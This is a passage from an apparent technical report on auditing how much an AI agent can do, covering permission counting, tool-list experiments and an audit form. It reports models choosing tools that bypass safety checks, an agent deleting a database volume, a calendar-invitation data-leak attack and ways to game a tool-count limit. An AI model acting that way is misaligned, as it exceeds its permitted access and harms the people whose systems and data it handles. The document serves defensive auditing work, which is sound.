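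Algorithms can also decide the problem for whole classes of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave one for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they admitted that such systems aren't very realistic. The problem is also decidable if no command can create new users or objects, but the calculation can take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* discusses their result alongside a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 result to mean that the problem is never decidable.

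The procedure for the Microsoft permission always finishes because the provider offers a fixed list of permissions and the auditor only adds to the set. An agent that can create accounts, tokens and cloud computers, each with its own permissions, is closer to the general case. For such an agent, the auditor can assume that it will obtain everything it conceivably could. This may raise false alarms, but if the agent still can't reach a certain permission under that assumption, it can't get it under the rules the auditor has written down.

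It also helps to leave trusted people out of the table, as Harrison and colleagues advise. An administrator could always give C a new token, so an analysis that includes the administrator's actions would find every agent unsafe. The auditor wants to know whether C could get a new token without the administrator's help.

Companies and researchers analyse permissions automatically despite the theorem. According to *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025), Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses an internal tool called Zelkova to verify that access policies don't grant unintended access. Zelkova avoids most of the difficulty because it examines what a policy allows as written, rather than every way that permissions might later change. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) does consider changes by modelling Google Cloud's permission system as a set of states and transitions, then checking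 policies against properties that the user specifies.

### Counting the requests that a cloud policy allows

An effective operation such as "read a file" counts once, whether the agent can read one file or a million. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, instead count the requests a policy allows and call this number the policy's "permissiveness". On AWS, customers write policies made of rules, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, possibly under conditions. A request is a combination of who is asking, the action, the resource and the circumstances. The policy allows a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

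The open-source tool *Quacky* translates the rules into a logical formula that is true for exactly the allowed requests. It then adds constraints that exclude impossible combinations, such as an action for files applied to something that isn't a file. A program called a model counter counts the combinations that make the formula true, without listing them. In one test with about 130,000 allowed requests, an ordinary solver that listed them one by one had found 3,446 after 20 minutes, while Quacky counted them all within a second.

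One of their examples is a simplified version of the permissions behind a data breach at Capital One, an American bank. An attacker took over a role with broad access to the bank's storage on AWS. The real policy isn't public, so the researchers modelled it as permission to list and read files in any bucket (a container for files). They compared this with two narrower policies. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical case in which the company has five buckets with 200 files each.

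| Files the policy allows reading | Possible names, up to 20 characters | Existing files in the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| `*`, a wildcard that matches any name | about 2.50 × 10³⁶ | 1,000 |
| everything in the bucket `firewall` | about 1.05 × 10²⁰ | 200 |
| two named files in that bucket | 2 | 2 |

The huge numbers come from counting every possible name of up to 20 characters. The researchers assumed that each character could be any of 66, which gives 66 + 66² + … + 66²⁰, or about 2.50 × 10³⁶ names. For the single bucket, the name has to begin with the nine characters `firewall/`, which leaves at most 11 free characters and about 1.05 × 10²⁰ names. The first two policies therefore differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶ in possible names but only by a factor of five in the constructed case.

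A wildcard dominates such a count because each character it leaves open multiplies the count by 66, while there are only a few hundred actions. AWS's storage service had 223 at the time. Allowing all of them on two named files would give at most 446 combinations of action and file, far fewer than allowing one action on one wildcard.

The count even depends on how long a bucket's name is, regardless of what the bucket contains. By the same arithmetic, a policy for a bucket called `logs` would allow about 19 million times as many names as a policy for one called `firewall`, because `logs` is four characters shorter.

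A mistake at AWS shows what the count can and can't detect. In December 2021, AWS changed a policy for its support service's automated systems and accidentally allowed `GetObject`, which reads a stored file. A bot published the change, users raised concerns, and AWS removed the action from the policy. The researchers analysed simplified versions of the three policies, with names of up to 100 characters.

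| Version | Actions | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With `GetObject` | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

The number of actions roughly doubled between the original and the corrected version, but the number of requests grew by a factor of about 4 × 10⁶⁶. `GetObject`, the action that caused the alarm, accounts for little of this growth. The researchers write that it increased permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but by their figures the increase was about 25%. Removing a different action, one that describes a job, left the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵, so the request count distinguishes actions that a plain action count treats alike. But it weights them by how many names they can apply to, not by how much they reveal.

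The researchers found a similar case in Microsoft's cloud, where they counted the requests allowed by two roles for logging in to virtual machines, one for ordinary users and one for administrators. The administrator role allows exactly twice as many, presumably because it has one more action that applies to the same machines. The count doesn't reflect that an administrator can do far more after logging in.

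Eiers and colleagues note that anyone who knows which resources exist can add them to the formula as a constraint. The tool then counts only requests for those resources, as in the last column of the Capital One table. This count is usually more meaningful for an agent. The record should still mention the wildcard, because it will also cover every file the company adds later.

Comparing two policies directly is often more useful than comparing their totals. The tool counts the requests that the first policy allows and the second doesn't, and then the reverse. If only one count is above zero, one policy is strictly broader. If both are, each policy allows something the other forbids. The method can also help tighten a policy. The program in *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) takes a maximum number of allowed requests and a list of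 requests that must still work, then narrows the policy until it satisfies both.

All these counts measure only what the credential permits, so an auditor still has to compare them with the agent's tools. In the constructed case, the wildcard policy allows an agent to read 1,000 files. If the agent's only tool opens files from the `firewall` bucket and the agent can't use the credential in any other way, it can read only 200 of them.

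## Checking whether a count predicts anything

Counting an agent's tools is much faster than working out its effective operations, so the count would still be useful if the two usually agreed. To be a valid measure, the count would have to rank agents in about the same order as their effective operations do, and it would have to rise and fall with something people want to avoid, such as errors or harm.

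Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. Rank *n* agents by tool count and again by effective operations, write *d* for the difference between an agent's two ranks, and calculate

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Comparing the rankings of agents A, B and C by tool count and by effective writes gives −1. Three invented agents are weak evidence about real ones, and a proper test would need a large sample of deployed agents.

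A count also has to be repeatable before it can predict anything. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans, whose developers counted its action space at several levels. They counted 87 operations offered through MCP, 2,089 specifications in the registry behind them, and about 2,300 programs that the platform can run. The largest figure is about 26 times the smallest for the same system.

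*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is another scientific example of how weakly a count can track what an agent can do. It presents a benchmark of 405 investigations into natural disasters and selects six general operations, one of which runs Python, that suffice for every task. Its registry also holds 170 specialised operations, which could make an agent's list far longer without bringing any more of the tasks within its reach.

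### Longer lists fill the context window and cause wrong choices

Tool counts best predict how much of the model's context window the tool definitions take up. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, put a typical description at roughly 200 tokens, so 100 tools would take up about 20,000 tokens before the user's request. In Anthropic's example, 58 tools take up 55,000 tokens, or about 950 each. More tools therefore take up more of the window, but the number of tokens per tool can vary nearly fivefold.

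Too many tools can also stop an agent from running. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compares two ways of giving tools to the model Qwen3.8-27B. When the agent received every definition in full, it succeeded on 90% of tasks with both 42 and 200 tools, but its token use per task rose from about 87,000 to 164,000. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context window and the agent couldn't run. An agent that reached the tools by writing code, much as Cloudflare's does, used about 4,700 tokens with 42 tools and 10,400 with 200. There were only ten tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by ten points, but the token figures depend little on chance. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions no longer fit at 752 tools from Alibaba Cloud's catalogue.

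Tool counts also give some indication of how often an agent picks the right tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and added 158 MCP tools for common applications. Normally the software showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When the researchers removed this filter and showed Gemini-2.5-Pro all 158, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. It also became less likely to use tools. On tasks where a tool would help, the share that it completed with one fell from 20.4% to 12.4%.

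The same model completed only 7.4% of the tasks with no MCP tools, so it did better with 158 tools than with none, and best with a filtered list. When results follow this kind of pattern, a count can't predict them unless someone also knows which list length works best.

Other experiments lengthened the list of tools and checked whether the model chose correctly. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports results for small, inexpensive models with up to 100 tools. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added invented tools as distractors to a list of 15.

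| Experiment | Model | Tools shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Pro | the current application's, then all 158 | tasks completed: 20.5% → 15.5% |
| *HumanMCP* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10, then 100 | right tool found: 98.4% → 88.2% |
| *Self-Evolving Agents* | Qwen2.5-7B | 15, then 120 | accuracy: 67.7% → 50.8% |

The cloud study found a similar fall on a public collection of tools, from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. The trend continues when a search program picks the tools before the model sees them. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct did worse as the library grew from 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 tools.

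Most of these models are small or no longer new, and the results for stronger ones are more mixed. *TRACER* (2026) tests a method that gives the model a few relevant tools. GPT-5.4 scored 4.7 points higher at choosing tools when given five instead of all 128, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. On a set of banking tasks, both models did best with the full list. Repantis and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists whose length varied with the request, and 87.1% of the time when it was always given five. A list of five can be too long if one tool would do, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right tool.

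Part of the effect comes from how similar the tools are. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 500 scientific tools didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt. It attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two heat calculators with slightly different assumptions, which crowd the right tool out of the search results and then confuse the model. Adding 400 clearly different tools might do much less harm.

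The wording of the definitions also matters. In *JTPRO* (2026), GPT-5 chose correctly from 1,000 tools 67.7% of the time. With the same tools, this rose to 78.7% after an automatic procedure improved the instructions and tool descriptions. That gain is about as large as the loss in *HumanMCP* from a tenfold increase in the number of tools.

All these experiments concern the number of tools *shown* to the model, not the number registered. They also measure skill. If many of the extra tools are redundant, a long list mostly means that the agent makes more mistakes, whereas auditors usually read it as a sign of a powerful agent. Whether those mistakes do any harm depends on what the wrongly chosen tools can do.

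### The same six tools, very different choices

Overwriting a database when a small correction would have been enough is a more serious mistake than confusing two search tools, which may waste a few seconds. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied the more serious kind of choice with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench.

It has 544 scenarios, each offering the agent six tools. Three have lower privileges and three have higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A lower-privilege tool makes the change through the normal HR system, which sends notifications and keeps an audit log. A higher-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database and bypasses the checks.

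Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient. This matters because an agent that uses a powerful tool when nothing else works is behaving sensibly.

The agent has up to five turns. To see how the agent reacts to failure, the benchmark returns a temporary error on its first call to each lower-privilege tool. A second call would succeed. The benchmark records a needless use of privilege if the agent calls a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

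Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made it much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

All eleven models had the same tools, and the count was always six, so neither the tool count nor effective operations can explain these differences. Even a good measure of breadth leaves out the model's habits, which here determined whether the problem was rare or occurred in most scenarios. Training can change those habits. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer lower privileges, its rate fell to 27.0%.

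The kind of privilege also mattered. Qwen3-8B chose a tool that bypassed safety checks in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered one, but a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 37.4%. An auditor who only counted powerful tools would miss this difference.

The researchers never varied the number of tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether it affects such choices. They suggest testing larger sets of tools.

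### Labels that show how powerful a tool is

In October 2026 another team, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, reran all 544 scenarios to test a simple remedy (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They added a label to each tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, and the label and instruction together.

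The table gives the rate of needless privilege for seven of their eight models. The first column of figures comes from Yang and colleagues, and the others come from the new runs.

| Model | Original study | Rerun | With labels | With labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% |
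| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Labels lowered the rate by up to 19.3 points. As a control, the researchers added labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time. These didn't help, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised the rate by 12.1 points.

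The improvement from labels alone is smaller than it looks, because the benchmark stops counting the use of a powerful tool against the agent once it has tried all three lower-privilege tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one lower-privilege tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it got errors from all three lower-privilege tools and then used the same powerful tool. With both labels and instruction, it tried the first tool again, which worked.

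That model generally followed this pattern. Labels reduced its premature use of powerful tools by 19.3 points but increased its delayed use by 15.1 points. The share of scenarios it completed without any powerful tool rose slightly, from 18.8% to 21.5%, and reached 51.1% only when the researchers added the instruction.

An agent can also have a low rate because it fails to do the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios in its unlabelled run because it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but no safer than giving the agent no tools.

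The behaviour itself can also be unstable. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun, although the scenarios were the same and the tool count would have been six both times. Parkinson and colleagues mention differences in the order of the tools and in how the models were run.

The labels might also be useful to auditors. A language model drafted them from the tools' names and descriptions, and the researchers checked samples by hand. An independent person who classified 150 of the tools agreed with 82% of the labels, and Cohen's kappa, which is similar to the measure Stein used, was 0.70. Counting the tools in the "administer" class would take some judgement, but it seems feasible.

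### Logs of calls leave out the actions nobody took

Both privilege studies used simulated tools, so they can't show how often real agents do anything risky. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agents in real use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. It then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

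Most calls carried little risk. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk, repairs to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A safeguard, such as restricted permissions, appeared to be present for 80% of calls, and a person appeared to be involved in 73%. Anthropic says the figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

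The ratings have other limits:

- They cover one provider's customers, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering.
- The sample consists of single calls. Anthropic can't reliably connect separate API requests into one session, so it can't see what a series of harmless calls adds up to.
- An agent that makes thousands of small edits has more weight in the sample than one that makes a single bank transfer.
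- Some calls were tests. The group with the highest average risk, 6.0, involved planting back doors to steal API keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls were evaluations.
- The scores come from Claude's general judgement and are better for comparing calls than for reading as absolute values.

The main limit of using logs to measure breadth is that they record the calls an agent made, not the actions available to it. Suppose two agents each read a thousand files, and one also has a token that can delete the company's database. Their logs look the same until the agent with the token uses it. The PocketOS agent's log would presumably have looked like any other coding agent's until the agent sent its single request to delete the volume.

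A log therefore can't replace a list of effective operations, but it can help test one. If agents with more effective writes also made more harmful calls, that would be good evidence that breadth matters in practice. Anthropic's published figures don't relate risk to the number of tools an agent had, so we can't use them to check this.

### What Android's permission lists predicted

Researchers have faced a similar problem with phone apps. An Android app declares a list of permissions, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The list is easy to count, and a long one looks suspicious.

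Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, checked whether apps needed the permissions they requested. Their program, Stowaway, identified an app's Android API calls, worked out which permissions those calls required, and compared them with the app's list. About a third of 940 apps requested at least one permission they didn't need. The researchers concluded that developers were mostly trying to request the right permissions but made mistakes because of poor documentation. An unneeded permission was therefore more often a sign of confusion than of bad intentions, although an attacker who took over the app could still use it.

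Unused permissions seem to be even more common in newer systems. In their proposal for "elastic" permissions, Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's analysis of cloud services in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Excess access this common may justify a general clean-up, but it can't be used to decide which workflows to fix first.

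Stowaway's method is also harder to apply to agents. An app's code shows which calls it can make, while an agent with a shell chooses its calls as it runs. One can compare the agent's scopes with its past calls, but it may later need a scope it hasn't used yet.

*A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) found that malicious Android apps requested more "dangerous" permissions on average than ordinary apps. But one permission, sending text messages, separated the two groups more clearly than the number of permissions did, because much of the malware made money by texting premium-rate numbers.

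Because malicious apps are rare, a permission count can differ on average between malicious and harmless apps and still flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose one app in 1,000 is malicious, and a cutoff on the permission count flags 80% of malicious apps and 20% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 apps, it flags 80 malicious ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about 0.4% of the flagged apps are malicious.

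Later work replaced the plain count with weights. In *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012) scored an app by how unusual its permissions were among other apps, which ranked malware much better than earlier methods. In a simplified version of such a score, a permission that a fraction *p* of apps request adds −log₂ *p* points. Ten permissions that half of all apps request add ten points in total, while one permission that only one app in 2,000 requests adds about eleven. An app with only the rare permission therefore ranks as riskier than an app with the ten common ones, although a plain count would rank it much lower.

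Rarity probably wouldn't work as well for agents. Shells and browsers are among the most powerful tools an agent can have, but they are also very common, so a rarity score would rate them as nearly harmless. It would make more sense to weight each tool by what it can reach. Researchers did learn more from which permissions were on the list than from how long the list was, and that lesson carries over to agents.

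### Why a rising count is still worth a look

Most of the problems so far come from comparing different systems. They are less serious when somebody compares an agent with its own earlier version, because the provider, the packaging and the way of counting are usually the same.

For any two versions of a tool list,

new count − old count = tools added − tools removed.

If the count rises by three, the developer must have added at least three tools. So whenever the count rises, a reviewer has specific new tools to look at.

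Suppose an agent has 12 tools on Monday and 14 on Friday. The reviewer needs to examine only the new tools and what they can do in combination with the others. If they are two more ways to search the same calendar, the review takes a few minutes. If one is a shell, the reviewer finds it within the week rather than after an incident. Because comparing the two counts takes so little effort, many false alarms would be acceptable.

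A rise in the count can serve as a warning, but a steady count doesn't show that an agent's access has stayed the same. Swapping one tool for another, broadening a scope or adding an operation to a provider's API can widen that access without raising the count.

Comparing the lists of tools and scopes catches more changes than comparing their lengths, and a program can do it just as easily. The program should report any change in a tool's name, description or input schema, and any change in the scopes on the agent's credentials. Someone also has to work out again from time to time which operations each scope allows, to catch changes in what a provider's API offers.

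Adding tools to the list shown to the model is also a reason to retest the agent, even if the new tools are harmless, because the experiments with longer lists suggest that the agent may become worse at choosing among the old ones.

### A study that would settle the question

None of these experiments varied the number of tools and the number of operations separately, so they can't show whether the number of tools predicts harm by itself or only when it rises with the number of operations. An experiment could test this by packaging the same operations into fewer or more tools.

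An experiment could use four versions of one agent:

| | 20 operations | 200 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tools | 2 operations per tool | 20 operations per tool |
| 40 tools | each operation split between 2 tools | 5 operations per tool |

Every task would need only operations that all four versions have. The researchers would run the agents in a sandbox, make some tools fail temporarily and hide malicious instructions in some files. They would then record how often each version picked a wrong tool, used more privilege than the task needed, followed a hidden instruction or did something irreversible. They should also record the length of the tool definitions, because merged tools tend to have longer ones.

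A difference between the rows would mean that the number of tools matters even when the operations stay the same, and a difference between the columns would mean that breadth matters. ToolPrivBench suggests running the whole experiment on several models, since an effect found in Qwen3-8B might be absent in Claude.

The number of runs depends on how rare the outcome is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

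7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 runs per version, fewer than the 544 scenarios in ToolPrivBench. If irreversible mistakes occurred in 0.8% of runs and the rate doubled, detecting it would take about 2,900. Giving all four versions the same tasks should reduce these numbers somewhat.

Serious accidents are too rare to study in a sandbox, so the experiment would need a companion study of agents in use. A large company or a model provider could record the tool count, scope count, effective operations and model of several thousand agents, then log every incident over the next year. It would also have to record how much work each agent did, because an agent that runs all day has more chances to cause an incident than one that runs once a week.

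The same records would be a large enough sample to calculate the rank correlation between tool counts and effective operations. The researchers could then predict the incidents from effective operations, the model and the amount of work, and check whether adding the tool count improved the predictions on agents they had set aside for testing. If it didn't, an organisation that already knew an agent's effective operations could stop counting its tools, except to detect changes in the list.

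## Reporting the breadth of an agent's action space

A report on an agent's breadth should let someone who never saw the configuration judge what the agent can do, and let the next auditor repeat the measurement. A tool count alone gives readers a poor idea of what the agent can do. Seven lines are usually enough to meet both goals.

| Line | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit and date | What counts as one tool and one operation, the date, and the version of each server and API description | Repackaged tools and new API releases change the figures |
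| 2. Tools | How many are registered, and how many would work if the agent called them today | A tool with an expired key works again once someone renews the key |
| 3. General-purpose tools | Each one by name, with the files, network addresses and programs it can use | One of these can outweigh the rest of the list, and its limits decide by how much |
| 4. Effective operations | Separate totals for operations that read, that write, and that nobody can undo | A single total ranks an agent that reads 40 things above one that sends mail |
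| 5. Resources | The accounts, projects, databases and other agents within reach | The same operation may apply to one repository or to a thousand |
| 6. Credentials | What each one allows, when it expires, where it is stored and who is responsible for it | Any tool that can read a file can use the token in it |
| 7. Changes | Every tool, scope and operation added or removed since the last report | Totals can stay level while the contents change |

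Line 4 counts irreversible operations separately, because otherwise a payment and a draft email would each count as one write. UK AISI, where Stein works, found that the number of MCP servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be irreversible.

An auditor also needs a way to record "I don't know". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a good convention, with "None" for something confirmed absent and "None found" when a search turned up no information. An empty line could mean either, and a reader in a hurry will probably take it to mean zero.

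### The form filled in for an agent with a shell

Suppose a month has passed since the last report on agent C, the hypothetical agent that manages a company's servers. At that time, it had one shell, one token for the whole hosting account, and 300 effective operations, 120 of which could write. Its developer has since added a tool for restarting servers and another for creating support tickets.

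| Line | Agent C |
|---|---|
| 1. Unit and date | 1 October 2026. One tool is one name in the list, and one operation is one endpoint with its method. API description dated 28 September |
| 2. Tools | 3 registered, 2 callable |
| 3. General-purpose tools | `shell`: runs as an ordinary user on one virtual machine, can change files in its home folder, can contact only the hosting provider's API, has Python |
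| 4. Effective operations | 304 at the hosting provider: 182 read and 122 write. Nobody can undo 15 of the writes. Changes to files on its own machine: open-ended |
| 5. Resources | All 12 servers and 4 databases in the account. Two databases hold customer data. Other agents: none found |
| 6. Credentials | Account token: allows everything, never expires, stored in a file that the shell can read, issued to the head of engineering. Ticket key: expired on 20 September, stored on the ticket server |
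| 7. Changes since 1 September | Tools added: `restart_server`, `create_ticket`. Operations added by the provider: 2 reads and 2 writes, one of which permanently deletes backups. Nothing removed |

C's tool count tripled in a month, but neither new tool added an effective operation. One restarts servers, which the shell could already do, and the other, the ticket tool, has an expired key. C's breadth still grew because the provider added four operations to its API that the old token allows. If someone renews the ticket key, C will gain one more write operation.

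The limits in line 3 need checking against line 4. C's shell can contact only one address, but if one of the 122 writes creates a new server, C might be able to start one with an ordinary internet connection and run its commands there. An auditor who finds such an operation should mention it next to the network limit.

### How NIST's workshop sorted tools

Several organisations have proposed ways to describe an agent's tools. NIST, the American standards agency, discussed the subject with about 140 experts at a workshop in January 2025. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the participants suggested sorting tools by what they do, what they can access, how risky they are, how reliable they are, what form they take (such as text or robot commands), how easy they are to monitor, and how much discretion the agent has in using them. The participants didn't settle on one of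 these, and some preferred to combine several.

NIST then developed two of the approaches. One sorts tools by function into perception (such as searching a database), reasoning (such as using a calculator or planning a task) and action. Action has seven types, including logging in, running code, making phone calls and controlling a robotic arm. UK AISI sorted its 177,436 tools into the same three groups. These categories help explain an agent to a newcomer, but they don't replace line 3, because NIST's "running code" type includes both file operations and code execution. A tool that only writes files therefore has the same label as a shell that can write files and do much more.

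NIST's other scheme sorts agents by access:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up documents to answer a question | Using one application through its screen or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | In-depth research on the web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

This grid is closer to the form, and an auditor can choose the column largely from lines 3 and 4. The row is harder to choose. C works on the company's own servers, which seem trusted, but if it reads their logs, it may also read text that strangers typed into a website. The grid also doesn't show how many writes an agent can perform, so an agent with two looks the same as one with 122.

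The workshop's risk-based approach is based on how severe the possible harm is, whether anyone can reverse it and whether its effects build up over time. NIST points out that the answers depend on where someone deploys the tool. A tool that sends mail is nearly harmless with a test account but could do more harm with the chief executive's. The form therefore records what someone would need to know to assess the risk in a particular deployment, and doesn't include a risk score.

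### Why a client shouldn't trust a stranger's labels

The Model Context Protocol lets a server's developer label each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which would save an auditor a lot of work if they were reliable. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the hints and gives the default a client should assume for any that the developer leaves out.

| Hint | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
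|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

A client might skip the confirmation box for a tool marked as read-only and show a warning for one marked as destructive. If an unknown server marks a tool that deletes files as read-only, a client that relies on this hint will run the deletion without giving the user a chance to stop it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information that it can't trust. The specification leaves each client to decide how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

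Counting labels is unreliable even when servers are honest, because many servers provide no hints at all. If the developer of agent A's tools left them out, a client would have to treat all 40 read-only tools as potentially destructive. The correct hints for an unrestricted shell are also the same as the values assumed when hints are missing, so a shell and an unlabelled tool for reading a calendar look identical. Hints from a company's own server are a reasonable first draft of line 4, but an auditor still has to compare them with the operations behind each tool.

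Labels on individual tools also don't show the risks of combining them. The post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data after reading one malicious message. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a calendar invitation, a calendar server and a tool for running code, none of which would have been enough alone. A reviewer can check for all three parts of the trifecta across lines 3 to 5 of the form. Developers are also trying to improve the labels, and the charter of Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations lists six competing proposals.

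### Good security advice can make the list longer

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, attributes damaging actions by agents to three causes in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The first two concern the breadth of an agent's action space. Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

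OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible, such as those that run a shell command or fetch any web address. If an application has to save its output to a file, for example, the developer should write a tool that only saves files. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app developers the same advice.

Following this advice usually raises the tool count. Replacing a shell with ten file tools raises the count from one to ten, but the agent can do much less. The agent may also perform worse, since agents with only a shell did better in experiments by Mak and colleagues than agents with a long list of narrow tools. OWASP's "where possible" allows for this. If a developer keeps the shell, the limits in line 3 become the main thing for a reviewer to examine.

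Two of OWASP's other examples show why the form has separate lines for tools and credentials. In one, a developer tries an extension, prefers another, and forgets to remove the first, which would still appear in line 2. In the other, a tool meant only for reading connects to a database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. If the tool accepts only fixed queries, line 4 lists it as a read and line 6 records the unused rights. If it accepts any SQL statement, those rights count as effective writes.

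### What the AI Agent Index records about 30 agents

The closest thing to a public collection of such reports is the Index by Staufer and colleagues, which describes 30 prominent agents as they were on 31 December 2025. To get in, an agent must have write access to a computer and be able to choose its own tools. It must also be capable of at least three tool calls in a row without help, among other conditions. There is no minimum number of tools. Agent A would fail the write-access test despite its 40 tools, while C would pass it with a single shell. (The Index would exclude both for other reasons, since it covers only products available to the public.)

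Write access works well as an entry criterion because whether an agent has it is a yes-or-no question that usually takes little judgement to answer. It isn't useful for comparing the included agents, since they all have it.

The Index has 45 fields for each agent, and one of them is "action space". For this field, the annotators checked whether the agent runs in a sandbox, whether it can affect the real world without a person's approval (or can be set up to do so), and which of its tools can write. The whole entry for Claude Code is "File system, bash commands, MCP". This is more informative than a tool count would be, because it names the shell, and "MCP" means that users can connect more tools. But readers have to look under other headings to learn that Claude Code is read-only by default, asks permission before editing files or running commands, and can write only to the folder where it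 started and its subfolders.

The annotators found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents, and the annotators found no guardrails for another nine. Seven of the 13 business agents had options for adding guardrails but no documented containment. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that developers share far more about features than about safety. An outsider can therefore often list an agent's general-purpose tools but not their limits, and line 3 requires both.

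These figures are based on what developers published, and some developers may have better protections than they disclose. The annotators didn't test the agents, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

Developers couldn't complete the form on their own even if they disclosed more. Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so customers can add tools the developer doesn't know about, and each customer supplies the credentials. The developer can list the built-in tools and their default limits, but only the customer can say which databases the agent reaches and whose token it uses.

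### How to pass a limit of 20 tools

Once an organisation has a count, somebody will want to set a limit on it. Suppose a company's policy allows each agent at most 20 tools, and one of its agents has 60, each of which performs a different operation. The developer could comply in any of these ways:

| What the developer does | Tool count afterwards | What the agent can do | Line of the form that shows it |
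|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the tools into 15, each with four modes | 15 | The same 60 operations | 4: the total stays at 60 |
| Replaces them with a shell that can read the token | 1 | Everything the token allows | 3: names the shell |
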